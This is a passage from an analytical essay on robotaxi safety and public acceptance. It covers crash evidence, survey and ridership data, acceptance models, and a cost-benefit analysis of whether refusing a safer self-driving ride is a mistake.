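In the first two rows, the fleet starts with a 10% chance of being faulty. For the new company, a single crash raises that chance to about one in two. For the established company, the third crash also multiplies the odds of a fault by 10, but they remain negligible, since even a sound fleet would have had about two crashes by then. The figures for the established company are far too precise, because real fleets can be anything between sound and faulty, but a more realistic model would still show the contrast between the two companies.

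The last row is for the same established company, but it gives little weight to the earlier record and starts with a 1% chance that an update introduced a fault. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles in about a week. A crash soon after an update deserves more attention than the company's long record alone would justify, particularly because every car may have the same fault.

The kind of crash matters as much as the number of crashes. If another driver hits a robotaxi stopped at a red light, passengers should hardly change their estimate of the odds that its software is faulty, because such a crash is about equally likely with sound software. If a robotaxi drives off with a person underneath, almost any passenger would want to know whether the company's other cars would do the same. Cruise's recall of all 950 of its cars after such a crash suggests that they might have.

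By this standard, the public's fear in April 2018 was partly justified. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles, and at the national death rate the chance of a death within that distance was only about 3%. The crash was therefore good evidence against Uber's programme, but much weaker evidence against companies with different software and working emergency brakes. People who became equally afraid of every self-driving car overreacted.

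The Santa Monica crash was more upsetting than the school-bus violations because it hurt a child, but the violations were probably stronger evidence of a fault. Even a very good driver could hit a child who runs out from behind an SUV, whereas 19 illegal passes in one city, some after an attempted repair, show that the cars were repeating the same mistake. Those passes don't count toward the average accident rate because no one was hurt.

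Shariff and colleagues suggest that officials could calm exaggerated fears with "fear placebos", cheap and highly visible gestures that don't interfere with the technology's real benefits. Such a gesture might be sensible after a crash that revealed nothing new. After the school-bus violations, though, it would have reassured parents without stopping the cars from passing the buses.

Discovering concealment can raise a passenger's estimate of the chance of a fault far more than any single crash in the table. Suppose she has relied on the established company's 100 million miles, and then learns that it would have published the same good record whatever its cars had done. The record is no longer evidence of their safety, so her estimate goes from 1 in 5.9 million back to the original 10%.

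Companies can seldom hide so much, because police and hospitals keep their own records, and in Austin the buses had cameras. Cruise hid only what happened after the collision, not the collision itself. But a passenger who learned of the omission had reason to wonder what else was missing from the company's reports. She could not have settled that question with a lower published crash rate and would have needed figures from someone other than Cruise.

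## Whether survey answers predict who rides

Most people surveyed about self-driving cars have never had to decide whether to ride in one. Waymo's weekly paid rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, yet most national surveys showed little sign that Americans as a whole had become more comfortable with self-driving cars or more convinced that they were safe.

### What people tell pollsters

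In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Of these, 71% said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% said "somewhat", and 7% said "very" or "extremely" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

A month earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be to ride in a fully driverless car if it were legal on British roads. About 23% were willing and 68% were unwilling. In both countries, 43% of people chose the most negative answer. This match is surprising because Pew asked Americans about comfort, YouGov asked Britons about willingness, and only the US had robotaxis in some of its cities. Many respondents to both surveys may have simply been saying whether they liked the idea.

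Gallup asked in October 2025 what mix of cars would make American roads safest. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 13% chose only driverless cars, down from 18% in 2018, while the share choosing only human-operated cars rose from 29% to 36%. The question was about all traffic, so someone could think a mixture safest and still happily take a robotaxi. But belief in the cars' safety fell while evidence for it was accumulating, because Waymo had driven nearly all of its driverless miles since the 2018 poll.

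Comfort with self-driving vehicles hardly changed either. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index, out of 100, that measures both how comfortable people are with these vehicles and how interested they are in buying one. The index was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in April 2026, when the company surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners.

The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where robotaxis operate. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* reports that only 9% rated robotaxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. In the previous year, 5% had used a robotaxi service and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. At least 67% had used neither, so most of the people who hadn't taken a robotaxi hadn't used Uber or Lyft either, and may not have been avoiding driverless cars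 in particular.

### How many people have ridden

Surveys also differ on how many Americans have been in a self-driving car. The table includes two more national surveys: the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults, which Batur and Pendyala describe, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens.

| Survey | Date | Had ridden |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October 2025 | 10% |
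| Pew | February 2026 | 5% |
| Transportation Heartbeat | February and March 2026 | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 4% |

The earliest survey has the highest share, even though the share should have grown as robotaxis spread to more cities. The wording of the questions explains some of this. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and a person who had tried one once on holiday might have said no.

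Gallup's figure of 10% of American adults, or about 27 million people, is too high to be right. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports over 14 million trips that year, more than triple the number in 2024, so the total for both years is under 20 million. Regular customers took many of those trips. Some trips carried several people, and other companies ran smaller services, but those extra riders can't plausibly make up the difference.

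Some respondents must have been thinking of another kind of car, such as a Tesla that steers itself while the driver watches the road. Only 58% of the vehicle owners in J.D. Power's 2026 survey correctly identified full automation. Survey answers can therefore be wrong about what people have done, as well as what they will do.

### Why ridership can grow while most people refuse

Waymo's ridership is much easier to count, though the company chooses when to publish a figure. The numbers below come from The Verge Today's *Waymo hits 100K* and Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

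| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. But on November 17 a spokesperson still said "over half a million", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 cars.

That is roughly 110 rides per car per week. Suppose a city has a million adults whose views match those of Americans overall. About 710,000 would be uncomfortable in a driverless car and never ride in one, while another 230,000 would be at least somewhat comfortable. If each of those 230,000 took one ride a week, they would need about 2,100 cars. Waymo had only about 1,000 around San Francisco at the start of 2026.

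The company could start with 1,000 cars in this city and double its ridership by adding another 1,000, without changing anyone's mind. As long as willing passengers outnumber the available seats, ridership depends on the number of cars, so it provides very little information about the 710,000.

Waymo also still provides only a small share of rides in California. *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (Donnelly, 2025) cites a state estimate that Uber and Lyft provide 300 to 320 million trips a year in the state, or about 6 million a week. Waymo provided about 357,000 a week in September 2026, its highest monthly rate in the state, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about one Waymo ride for every 17 with Uber or Lyft.

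New cities fit the same pattern. Tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That is plenty of customers for a new fleet, but a small fraction of the three cities' residents.

Waymo had long waits and high prices in 2025, which are signs that a company has too few cars for the people who want them. More recent figures are harder to interpret. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

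Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand. If so, Waymo is running short of eager passengers in California and will need less eager ones to keep growing there. Ridership would then begin to provide evidence about the reluctant majority. But Hubbard also notes that the company was preparing to expand into new areas, and that its cars stayed off freeways for part of the summer. Rides recovered strongly in September.

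Regulators can also reduce ridership without any change in what passengers want. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A passenger who stopped taking Waymo to the airport that month may have done so because the trip now took too long.

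### Riders and everyone else

In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Bishop reports a similar contrast on Pew's stricter measure, with 40% of riders and 5% of other people saying they would be very or extremely comfortable.

It is tempting to conclude that one ride cures most people's unease. But comfortable people may simply be more likely to ride. The Transportation Heartbeat figures imply roughly the following for every 100 adults:

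| | Comfortable riding alone | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Have not ridden | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If riding never changes anyone's mind, then 5 of the 25 comfortable people (20%) chose to ride, as did 2 of the other 75 (just under 3%). Selection alone can explain the whole gap if comfortable people are seven or eight times as likely to ride.

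A difference of that size would not be unusual. In the same survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Younger and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars, so some selection is almost certain.

Suppose instead that riders start out no more comfortable than anyone else. Riding would then have to make about two-thirds of the uneasy ones comfortable to raise the comfortable share from 21% to 72%. The two explanations fit the table equally well, but if everyone in the country took a ride, about 25% would be comfortable under the first and 72% under the second.

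Flat national survey results can't show whether riding caused the 51-point gap. Only 7% of people had ridden, so even if riding caused the entire gap, it would have raised the national figure by less than 4 points. J.D. Power's index could easily miss a change that small.

Batur and Pendyala report that people who had never ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely as people who had to want to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. If being unable to take over were what kept most people from riding, those who rode anyway should have wanted that ability less. The result is evidence against that explanation, but not very strong evidence, because three in four people agreed with the statement and it is hard to object to having a way out when something has already gone wrong.

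### What a first ride changes

J.D. Power asked robotaxi riders in 2023 how the ride had affected their trust in the technology. CBT News reports that 51% had kept the high trust they started with, 47% had gained confidence and 2% had lost it. In the same study, only 20% of consumers nationally were comfortable with companies testing the technology near them, according to J.D. Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023). These results suggest that riders trust the technology more than the general public does partly because people who already trust it are more likely to ride, and partly because riding increases their trust.

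People don't always accurately remember how they felt before a good experience, though, and may exaggerate how much it changed them. Questioning the same passengers before and after their first ride would avoid that problem, but it would still cover only people who agreed to ride. Curiosity was the most common reason for a first trip (40%), followed by recommendations from friends or colleagues (37%). A ride that reassures someone who was already curious might not reassure someone who has to be persuaded to ride.

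Random assignment deals with selection more directly. Suppose researchers pick 2,000 residents of a city and offer a random half a free first ride, which 400 accept. A month later, 35% of all those offered a ride would be comfortable in a robotaxi, compared with 25% of the other half. The offer has therefore made 100 more people comfortable. If it affected comfort only by getting people to ride, then riding made 100 of the 400 who accepted comfortable, or 25%.

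The analysis must include the 600 people who turned down the offer. Comparing only the 400 riders with people who never received an offer would reintroduce selection bias, because the 400 were probably more comfortable to begin with. Even this experiment couldn't show how a ride would affect the 600, who most resemble the reluctant majority.

In what looks like a before-and-after study, Waymo (2026) says that access to its cars for commuting cut reported stress among young summer interns from 86% to 43%. The interns may well have been less stressed, but a reliable taxi with a driver might have helped them as much.

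Comparing cities raises the same difficulty. J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) surveyed 773 people in five cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationally. Confidence in riding in a self-driving vehicle was 76% among robotaxi riders, 34% among people in those cities who had seen robotaxis but not ridden in one, and 20% among the general population.

Among non-riders in the five cities, 34% were confident in the cars, 14 points more than in the country as a whole. This is notable because some of the keenest people in those cities had already become riders, which should have left the non-riders less confident than residents overall. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured them, or people there may have been more open to the technology to begin with.

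Kothari reports a similar difference among women. In Waymo's service areas, 56% worried more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% elsewhere.

Obi (2026), a company whose app compares taxi and ride-hailing fares, reported that 63% of people were comfortable with self-driving cars, up from 35% in spring 2025. But the later survey covered 2,002 consumers in states with robotaxi services, and the earlier one covered a little over 500 riders in three cities. Much of the 28-point rise in less than a year probably comes from this change of sample, since J.D. Power's index didn't move at all.

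London could provide a better test, because Waymo has listed it among its next cities. In the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 29% of the 1,053 Londoners surveyed said they would be likely to use robotaxis. Pollsters could survey the same people again a year after a launch to find out how many of the 29% had ridden in one, and how many of the others had.

### What riders choose on

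Passengers' reasons for riding often differ from other people's reasons for not riding. In May, YouGov's American poll asked people to choose any number of advantages and disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a human driver.

| Advantage | Chosen by | Disadvantage | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tipping | 45% | Technical malfunctions | 59% |
| Available at all hours | 40% | Drivers losing their jobs | 59% |
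| No social interaction | 34% | Trouble with unexpected situations | 53% |
| Less risk of harm from a driver | 29% | No human assistance | 49% |
| More privacy | 26% | Confusion over liability | 40% |
| Fewer accidents | 17% | No social interaction | 27% |

Concerns about safety and jobs top the list of disadvantages, but fewer accidents comes near the bottom of the advantages. Some people evidently think of crashes as a reason to refuse a robotaxi, but think of avoiding tips and small talk as reasons to take one. Only 4% of these respondents had ridden in one, so the answers mostly describe what people expect.

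Safety from the driver is separate from safety on the road. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, and 13% said the same of services like Uber and Lyft. A woman travelling home alone at night could reasonably choose a robotaxi to avoid harassment or crime, even if she thought it slightly more likely to crash.

In its 2024 study, J.D. Power asked robotaxi riders whether they would choose a robotaxi or a car with a human driver if the cost were the same. For a trip with a private conversation, 77% preferred the robotaxi, but in an unfamiliar area riders tended to prefer the human driver. Riders rated the whole experience 8.53 out of 10, the way the car obeyed traffic laws 8.36, and the way it handled normal traffic 8.30, so the quality of the driving does seem to matter to people once they are inside.

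J.D. Power concluded that people were still using robotaxis as a novelty, because the fares and the area covered didn't meet their everyday needs. Frequent users have since become important enough to Waymo that it offers them a paid membership, with benefits including shorter waits and 10% credit on rides (Waymo, 2026).

In the first half of 2025, a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost on average 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, and passengers waited longer for it than for either. Yet 70% of the people who had used Waymo preferred it to both, according to In Business Magazine's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Low fares and short waits therefore don't explain why customers chose Waymo.

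The price gap had narrowed by the end of the year. Between late November and January 1, Obi found median fares of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft. With a 15% tip, the median Uber fare came to $17.18, 7 cents less than Waymo's. Tesla's median fare was $7.39, but an employee still rode along to monitor the cars, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that customers waited longer for them.

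Before any tip, Waymo cost $2.31 more than Uber, and passengers could have been paying the extra for safety. By Waymo's figures, a five-mile ride in San Francisco lowers the risk of serious injury by nearly two in a million compared with an average human driver. Someone who paid $2.31 purely for that reduction would be valuing the prevention of one serious-injury crash at about $1.2 million. That isn't an absurd amount, so the fares are compatible with a desire for safety, but they are equally compatible with a desire for something else, such as a quiet ride.

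A choice experiment can separate such motives. Researchers show people many pairs of imaginary rides that differ in price, waiting time, crash rate and whether there is a driver, and record which ride they pick. If people will pay $3 more to avoid a driver when the crash rates are equal, but only 20 cents more for half the crash rate, privacy is the stronger attraction. The results still show only what people say they would choose, and they depend on people believing the crash rates they read. Pollsters who described a "100 percent safe" robotaxi had the same problem.

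### Models of acceptance

Most academic research on who will use self-driving cars starts from a general theory of why people adopt technology. The best known is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why office workers did or didn't use new software. In this model, people intend to use something if they find it useful and easy to use, and that intention leads them to use it.

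In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined that model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. In UTAUT, people's intention to use a technology depends mainly on how much they expect it to help them, how much effort they expect it to take, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. Whether they then use it depends on that intention and on "facilitating conditions", the practical circumstances that make use possible.

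Researchers who apply these models to self-driving cars usually add trust and perceived risk. They ask people to rate statements such as "I would feel safe in this car" and "I intend to use one when it is available", and then estimate how strongly each belief is related to intention. In meta-analyses, which combine many such studies, usefulness and trust are generally more closely related to intention than perceived risk is.

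Perceived risk may still matter. Someone who thinks the car is dangerous will probably also distrust it and see little use for it. In a model that includes all three beliefs, an effect that began with fear of a crash may then show up as an effect of trust. Usefulness can also include safety, since a car that prevents crashes is useful. So the ranking of the factors depends partly on how researchers divide a single opinion into separate factors.

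A larger weakness is that most of these studies measure whether people intend to ride, not whether they do. People rate their beliefs and intentions on the same questionnaire, and those who like the idea of the car tend to give high ratings throughout, so the model may seem to predict intentions better than it does. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments on various kinds of behaviour in which researchers changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

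Facilitating conditions are probably the part of UTAUT that best explains Waymo's growth. For a robotaxi, the main one is whether a car can reach you. A woman in Tampa who was willing to ride in 2025 couldn't, but in late 2026 she could, so ridership could grow without any change in her intention.

Availability alone doesn't get most people to ride, though. In YouGov's May poll, 19% of Americans believed their city or town had driverless taxis, but only 3% of all Americans had ridden in one there. About five in six of those who believed the taxis were available locally had not taken one there.

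### Safer, or safe enough

The same poll suggests that most people who want to ride in a driverless car are not motivated by a belief that it is safer. When YouGov asked people if they would want to ride in one, 4% said they already had, 13% said "definitely" and 19% said "probably", a total of 36%. But only 7% thought that a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person. Even if all of that 7% were among the 36%, about four in five of the 36% did not think the car was safer.

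Predicting who will ride from views on safety alone is a serious problem because most people who are open to riding have not accepted step 1 of the argument from the average, that the cars crash less. They may be curious or not want to talk to a driver, and some may ride only once.

People willing to ride may still care a great deal about safety. On another question, 29% said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a driverless car, which is much closer to the 36% who were willing to ride. The totals don't show how far the two groups overlap, but people may well require only that the car be safe enough and then choose on price, waiting time or privacy, as most of us do with airlines.

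On this view, perceived safety should predict who refuses to ride much better than it predicts how often willing passengers ride. The actual crash rate should predict neither very well while so few people believe it. YouGov found that 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a self-driving car. If Waymo halved its rate of serious-injury crashes again, the risk on a five-mile ride would fall by another 1 in 36 million, which would probably attract fewer new passengers than a shorter wait. Waymo could lose far more passengers than it would gain from that improvement if a series of crashes made its current customers doubt the car was safe enough, including those who had never thought it was safer than a human driver.

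## Whether refusing a safer car is a mistake

Suppose a passenger has read Waymo's crash record and believes it, but still orders a taxi with a human driver. On the normative version of the argument from the average, she is making a mistake because she turned down the safer of two similar rides. This claim is easiest to defend when the safety margin is as large as Waymo's, but people have also made it about much smaller margins.

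### The case for a small improvement

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If every car drove itself and was only 10% safer than the average human driver, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Waiting for a better car could therefore lead to thousands of avoidable deaths a year.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, developed this argument in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model estimated road deaths over several decades in 500 scenarios. These varied how quickly people adopted the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and whether ordinary cars became safer too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios:

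| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when introduced | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* puts the difference at about 500,000 lives between 2020 and 2050.

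Cars that are only 10% safer save very few of those lives. The number saved in a year is roughly the number of deaths without self-driving cars, times the share of miles they drive, times the reduction in risk. If there would otherwise be 40,000 deaths, self-driving cars that drive 1% of miles and reduce risk by 10% save 40 lives. With 80% of miles and a 90% reduction, they save 28,800. Early introduction saves more lives in the model because the cars improve by driving and people take decades to switch.

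The model also assumes that people will switch. In RAND's early scenario, some buyers are already waiting in line in 2020, and convenience and familiarity eventually win over the rest. The interactive version lets readers change how many years the cars take to reach 80% of miles, but it always assumes they get there. Yet only 11% of the Americans in Shariff and colleagues' first study would ride in a car that was 10% safer than average. If self-driving cars reached only 8% of miles, the 28,800 lives a year would fall to 2,880. The model estimates what would happen if people accepted the cars, so it can't show that a small safety improvement would persuade them to.

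Koopman told Science News that a self-driving car should be perhaps ten times as safe as a human driver before release, because tests and simulations miss strange events and a car that seems 10% safer might be more dangerous. Kalra replied that waiting for such a margin would lead to more deaths, but she has reservations about the lowest threshold too. She told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

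Waymo has largely avoided this dilemma, at least for serious injuries, because its cars are so much safer than human drivers. Any company that wants permission to operate cars that are only slightly safer still faces it.

### Is there a double standard?

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) accuses the public of holding machines to a standard it doesn't apply to people. He points out that Waymo's stalled cars made the local news after the San Francisco power cut, although nobody was injured. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths did not make the news. He argues that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars.

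The comparison with 115 deaths is weaker than it looks because Waymo drives far fewer miles. At about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, 115 deaths correspond to roughly 10 billion miles of driving. Waymo's whole fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, and human drivers would take about five months at that pace to cause one death. A single day without a death in Waymo's fleet is therefore almost no evidence that its cars are safer. Slotkin also cites Waymo's crash rate, which is better evidence.

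It is also unclear whether people find deaths caused by human drivers acceptable. Most of the South Koreans whom Liu and colleagues surveyed also rejected the present risk of ordinary driving, which they put up with because they need to get around. Slotkin argues that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard because drivers overrate themselves, but lowering drivers' opinions of themselves barely changed what people required of a self-driving car.

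Still, anyone who refuses a robotaxi because it might kill her should be able to explain why she prefers a taxi that is more likely to kill her. She could give several reasons.

### Fear, fairness and someone to blame

If a passenger would be tense for twenty minutes in a robotaxi but relaxed in a taxi, the rides differ too much for her to choose between them on risk alone. Her fear and strain are bad for her even if the danger is tiny.

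People can also reasonably care about how a risk comes about. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He also denies that people should accept a risk just because it is smaller than one they already accept. For example, a man who cycles to work has not, by doing so, agreed to let a factory expose him to every smaller risk.

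This argument is weaker for robotaxi passengers than for the cyclist beside them. The factory's risk would add to the risk of cycling, but a robotaxi ride replaces a taxi ride, so it is fair to compare the risks of the two rides. The passenger also chooses the ride and benefits from it, while the cyclist does neither and so has a stronger complaint if the cars make him less safe.

Control is a somewhat better reason to refuse, since a passenger can ask a taxi driver to slow down. She may also want someone to be held responsible for a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its only occupant is asleep. The police arrest the occupant. They consider the law on such cases unsettled, and propose holding the computer to the same standard as a human driver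 and making the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. Under their proposal, a good average safety record would not excuse a negligent death, just as saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a person who kills someone.

### Who bears the remaining risk

An average can improve while some people become less safe. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, describes an extreme case. Self-driving cars replace all others overnight, and yearly road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But every victim is now a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject this, and with good reason.

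The example shows that the number of deaths isn't all that matters, but not that the old roads were better, because going back to them would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. The obvious response would be to keep the cars and urgently fix how they drive near schools. Koopman agrees that saving lives is good, but he rejects the idea that a company has done enough once its cars are safer than human drivers on average.

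Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) made that average a central test. Under its second rule, as quoted by Koopman and Widen, licensing automated cars isn't justifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". This makes a better average necessary but leaves room for other objections. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, treats a better average as sufficient, calling automated driving an ethical imperative *if* it causes fewer accidents. Koopman and Widen consider a positive balance necessary but insufficient.

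Koopman would add further minimum standards, and a car would have to meet all of them. For example, it should not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk, or drive in ways that could lead a human driver to lose their licence. It should also avoid crashes about as well as a competent professional driver.

The rule against shifting risk has a precedent. Bonnefon describes how the European Union banned bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars, after British experts estimated that they killed two or three extra pedestrians a year in the United Kingdom. Software could shift risk less visibly. A car that always passed a little closer to cyclists would make its passengers slightly safer and the cyclists less safe, and the effect might appear only in statistics for a whole fleet.

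But Bonnefon also raises a difficulty for Koopman's rule against increasing any group's risk. Today's distribution of deaths reflects drivers' reflexes and the design of roads, and nobody chose it because it was fair. Applied strictly, the rule could forbid a software change that would save 1,000 pedestrians a year but kill ten more passengers. The rule is more convincing if it requires companies to justify shifting risk onto a group than if it bans such shifts outright.

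Waymo's figures show no such transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists. Slotkin cites reductions of 93% in pedestrian injuries and 84% in cyclist crashes, over about 220 million miles. The way Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin is closer to what worries Koopman, because it was repeated, illegal and dangerous to children. A passenger could refuse to pay Waymo for that reason, but her objection would be moral, since the passes hardly affected her own safety.

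### The value of one safer ride

Whether fear and strain justify refusing a ride depends on how bad they are compared with the safety gain. One way to compare them is to express both in dollars.

American transport officials already do this for safety. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes. The figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of a particular person.

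The US Department of Transportation (2024) valued preventing an incapacitating injury at $1,254,700 when its value for preventing a death was $13.2 million. Applying the same ratio to today's value for a death gives about $1.35 million. On a medical scale in *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, preventing a serious injury is worth 0.105 times as much as preventing a death, or about $1.49 million.

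About one in ten of the serious crashes expected from human drivers would be fatal, judging by the roughly six fatal crashes among the 58 expected over Waymo's mileage. Assuming one victim per crash, the average value of avoiding a serious crash is

0.9 × $1.35 million + 0.1 × $14.2 million ≈ $2.635 million.

A million five-mile Waymo rides avoid about 1.01 such crashes, so the safety gain is worth about $2.67 per ride. If fares and journey times are equal, and a passenger would pay more than that to make the robotaxi ride as pleasant as the taxi ride, refusing the robotaxi is consistent with weighing costs and benefits.

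A little unpleasantness would outweigh the safety gain. The same 2024 guidance sets the value of time spent waiting or standing at $38.80 an hour, twice the $19.40 for personal travel in a vehicle, so the safety gain is worth about four minutes of waiting. If twenty minutes in a robotaxi felt as bad as twenty minutes at a bus stop, the extra unpleasantness would cost about $6.50, and refusal would easily pass the test.

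The break-even point changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even per ride |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $2.67 |
| None of the avoided crashes is fatal | $1.37 |
| All of the avoided crashes are fatal | $14.39 |
| Lowest and highest official values of a statistical life | $1.60 to $3.74 |
| Half the harm falls on people outside the car, and she ignores it | $1.34 |
| Less serious injuries count too | $4.51 to $6.52 |
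| The taxi driver has 66% fewer crashes than average | $0.81 |
| The self-driving car is only 10% safer than average | $0.28 |

The official range comes from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which recommends testing values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million around the earlier figure of $13.2 million. The estimate in the row for less serious injuries depends on how severe those injuries are. In San Francisco, where human drivers crash more, the main estimate roughly doubles to $5, but in Phoenix it is less than $1.35.

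The break-even point rises above $7 only if we assume, unrealistically, that every avoided crash is fatal. So a passenger who strongly dislikes riding in a robotaxi can refuse one ride without undervaluing her safety. A passenger who dislikes it only slightly has a weaker case for refusing, unless the human-driven taxi is also cheaper or quicker.

The last row matters most to the case for a small improvement. A car that is 10% safer could save 4,000 lives a year if it replaced all other cars, but the added safety is worth only 28 cents a ride to each passenger. A passenger could reasonably give that up to avoid even slight discomfort. If she has a duty to ride, it must rest mainly on the benefit to other people, including those whom later versions of the car would save.

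The same method applies to the hypothetical company whose cars brake hard for no visible reason on one ride in ten. If its cars are as safe as Waymo's, refusing them makes sense only for passengers who find each fright worse than losing about $27. Some passengers would pay that much to avoid a sudden stop, but most probably wouldn't.

Wanting someone to answer for a crash can justify much less on this calculation, and it is a much better reason to change the law than to take a taxi. Accountability matters to the passenger only if there is a crash, and the chance of a serious one on a five-mile Waymo ride is about 1 in 18 million. To outweigh $2.67, having a human driver to hold responsible would have to be worth about $48 million to her in each serious crash, more than three times the official value of preventing a death.

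The passenger has to choose between less fear and less danger, even if some people will object to putting a price on fear. The calculation shows only what her choice implies, not that she ought to value safety as much as the average person does. A parent of small children might well value it more.

### One ride and five thousand

Someone who takes 500 rides a year for ten years gains about $13,000 worth of safety by choosing Waymo over average human drivers. It would be a mistake to dismiss this substantial benefit because each ride contributes so little.

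But the unpleasantness adds up too. If every ride costs her $5 in strain, the total over 5,000 rides is $25,000. Refusing all of them is as reasonable as refusing one, because the safety benefit and the strain are multiplied by the same number.

Taking many rides changes the answer only if her fear fades. Suppose she would pay $20 to avoid the fear of the first ride, and 10% less for each ride after that than for the one before. On the first ride, the fear outweighs the safety gain. But the fear would never total more than $200, and the total safety gain would exceed that after about 75 rides, or about eight weeks at 500 rides a year.

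She can't know whether her fear will fade. If it stays at $20 a ride, a trial of ten rides will have cost her $200 in fear for about $27 worth of safety. If it fades, she stands to gain about $13,000 over ten years, so even a one-in-ten chance of that would make the trial worthwhile. A regular taxi user who refuses to try a robotaxi may therefore be making a mistake, although a tourist who refuses a single ride is not. However, the evidence that passengers' fear fades is limited, and most of it comes from people who chose to ride.

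### Fear that rests on a false belief

The hardest case is a passenger whose real fear rests on a false belief. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that Waymo's cars crash twice as often as taxis. The belief makes her so tense that she would pay $10 to avoid the ride.

The passenger is wrong to think the self-driving car would crash more often, but riding in it would still make her tense. Avoiding that tension is worth more than $2.67 to her, so she is better off refusing tonight's ride.

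Whether she is making a mistake over the longer term depends on how she would react if she learned the truth. If ten minutes with the crash figures would calm her, her mistake is failing to check them, because she gives up a safer ride every evening. That mistake is understandable, since most of the figures come from a company that wants her business, but she could also look at the IIHS researchers' estimate.

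If she accepts the figures and is still afraid, her fear is no longer based on the false belief. She is like someone who knows flying is safe and dreads it anyway. Many people may be in this position, since dread of the self-driving taxi stayed high in Liu and colleagues' experiments even when the taxi was much safer. She may have good reason to try to overcome her fear, as many nervous flyers do, but repeating the crash rate to her won't help.

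### Sunstein and Slovic

Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagree about how far officials should let a widely shared fear guide policy.

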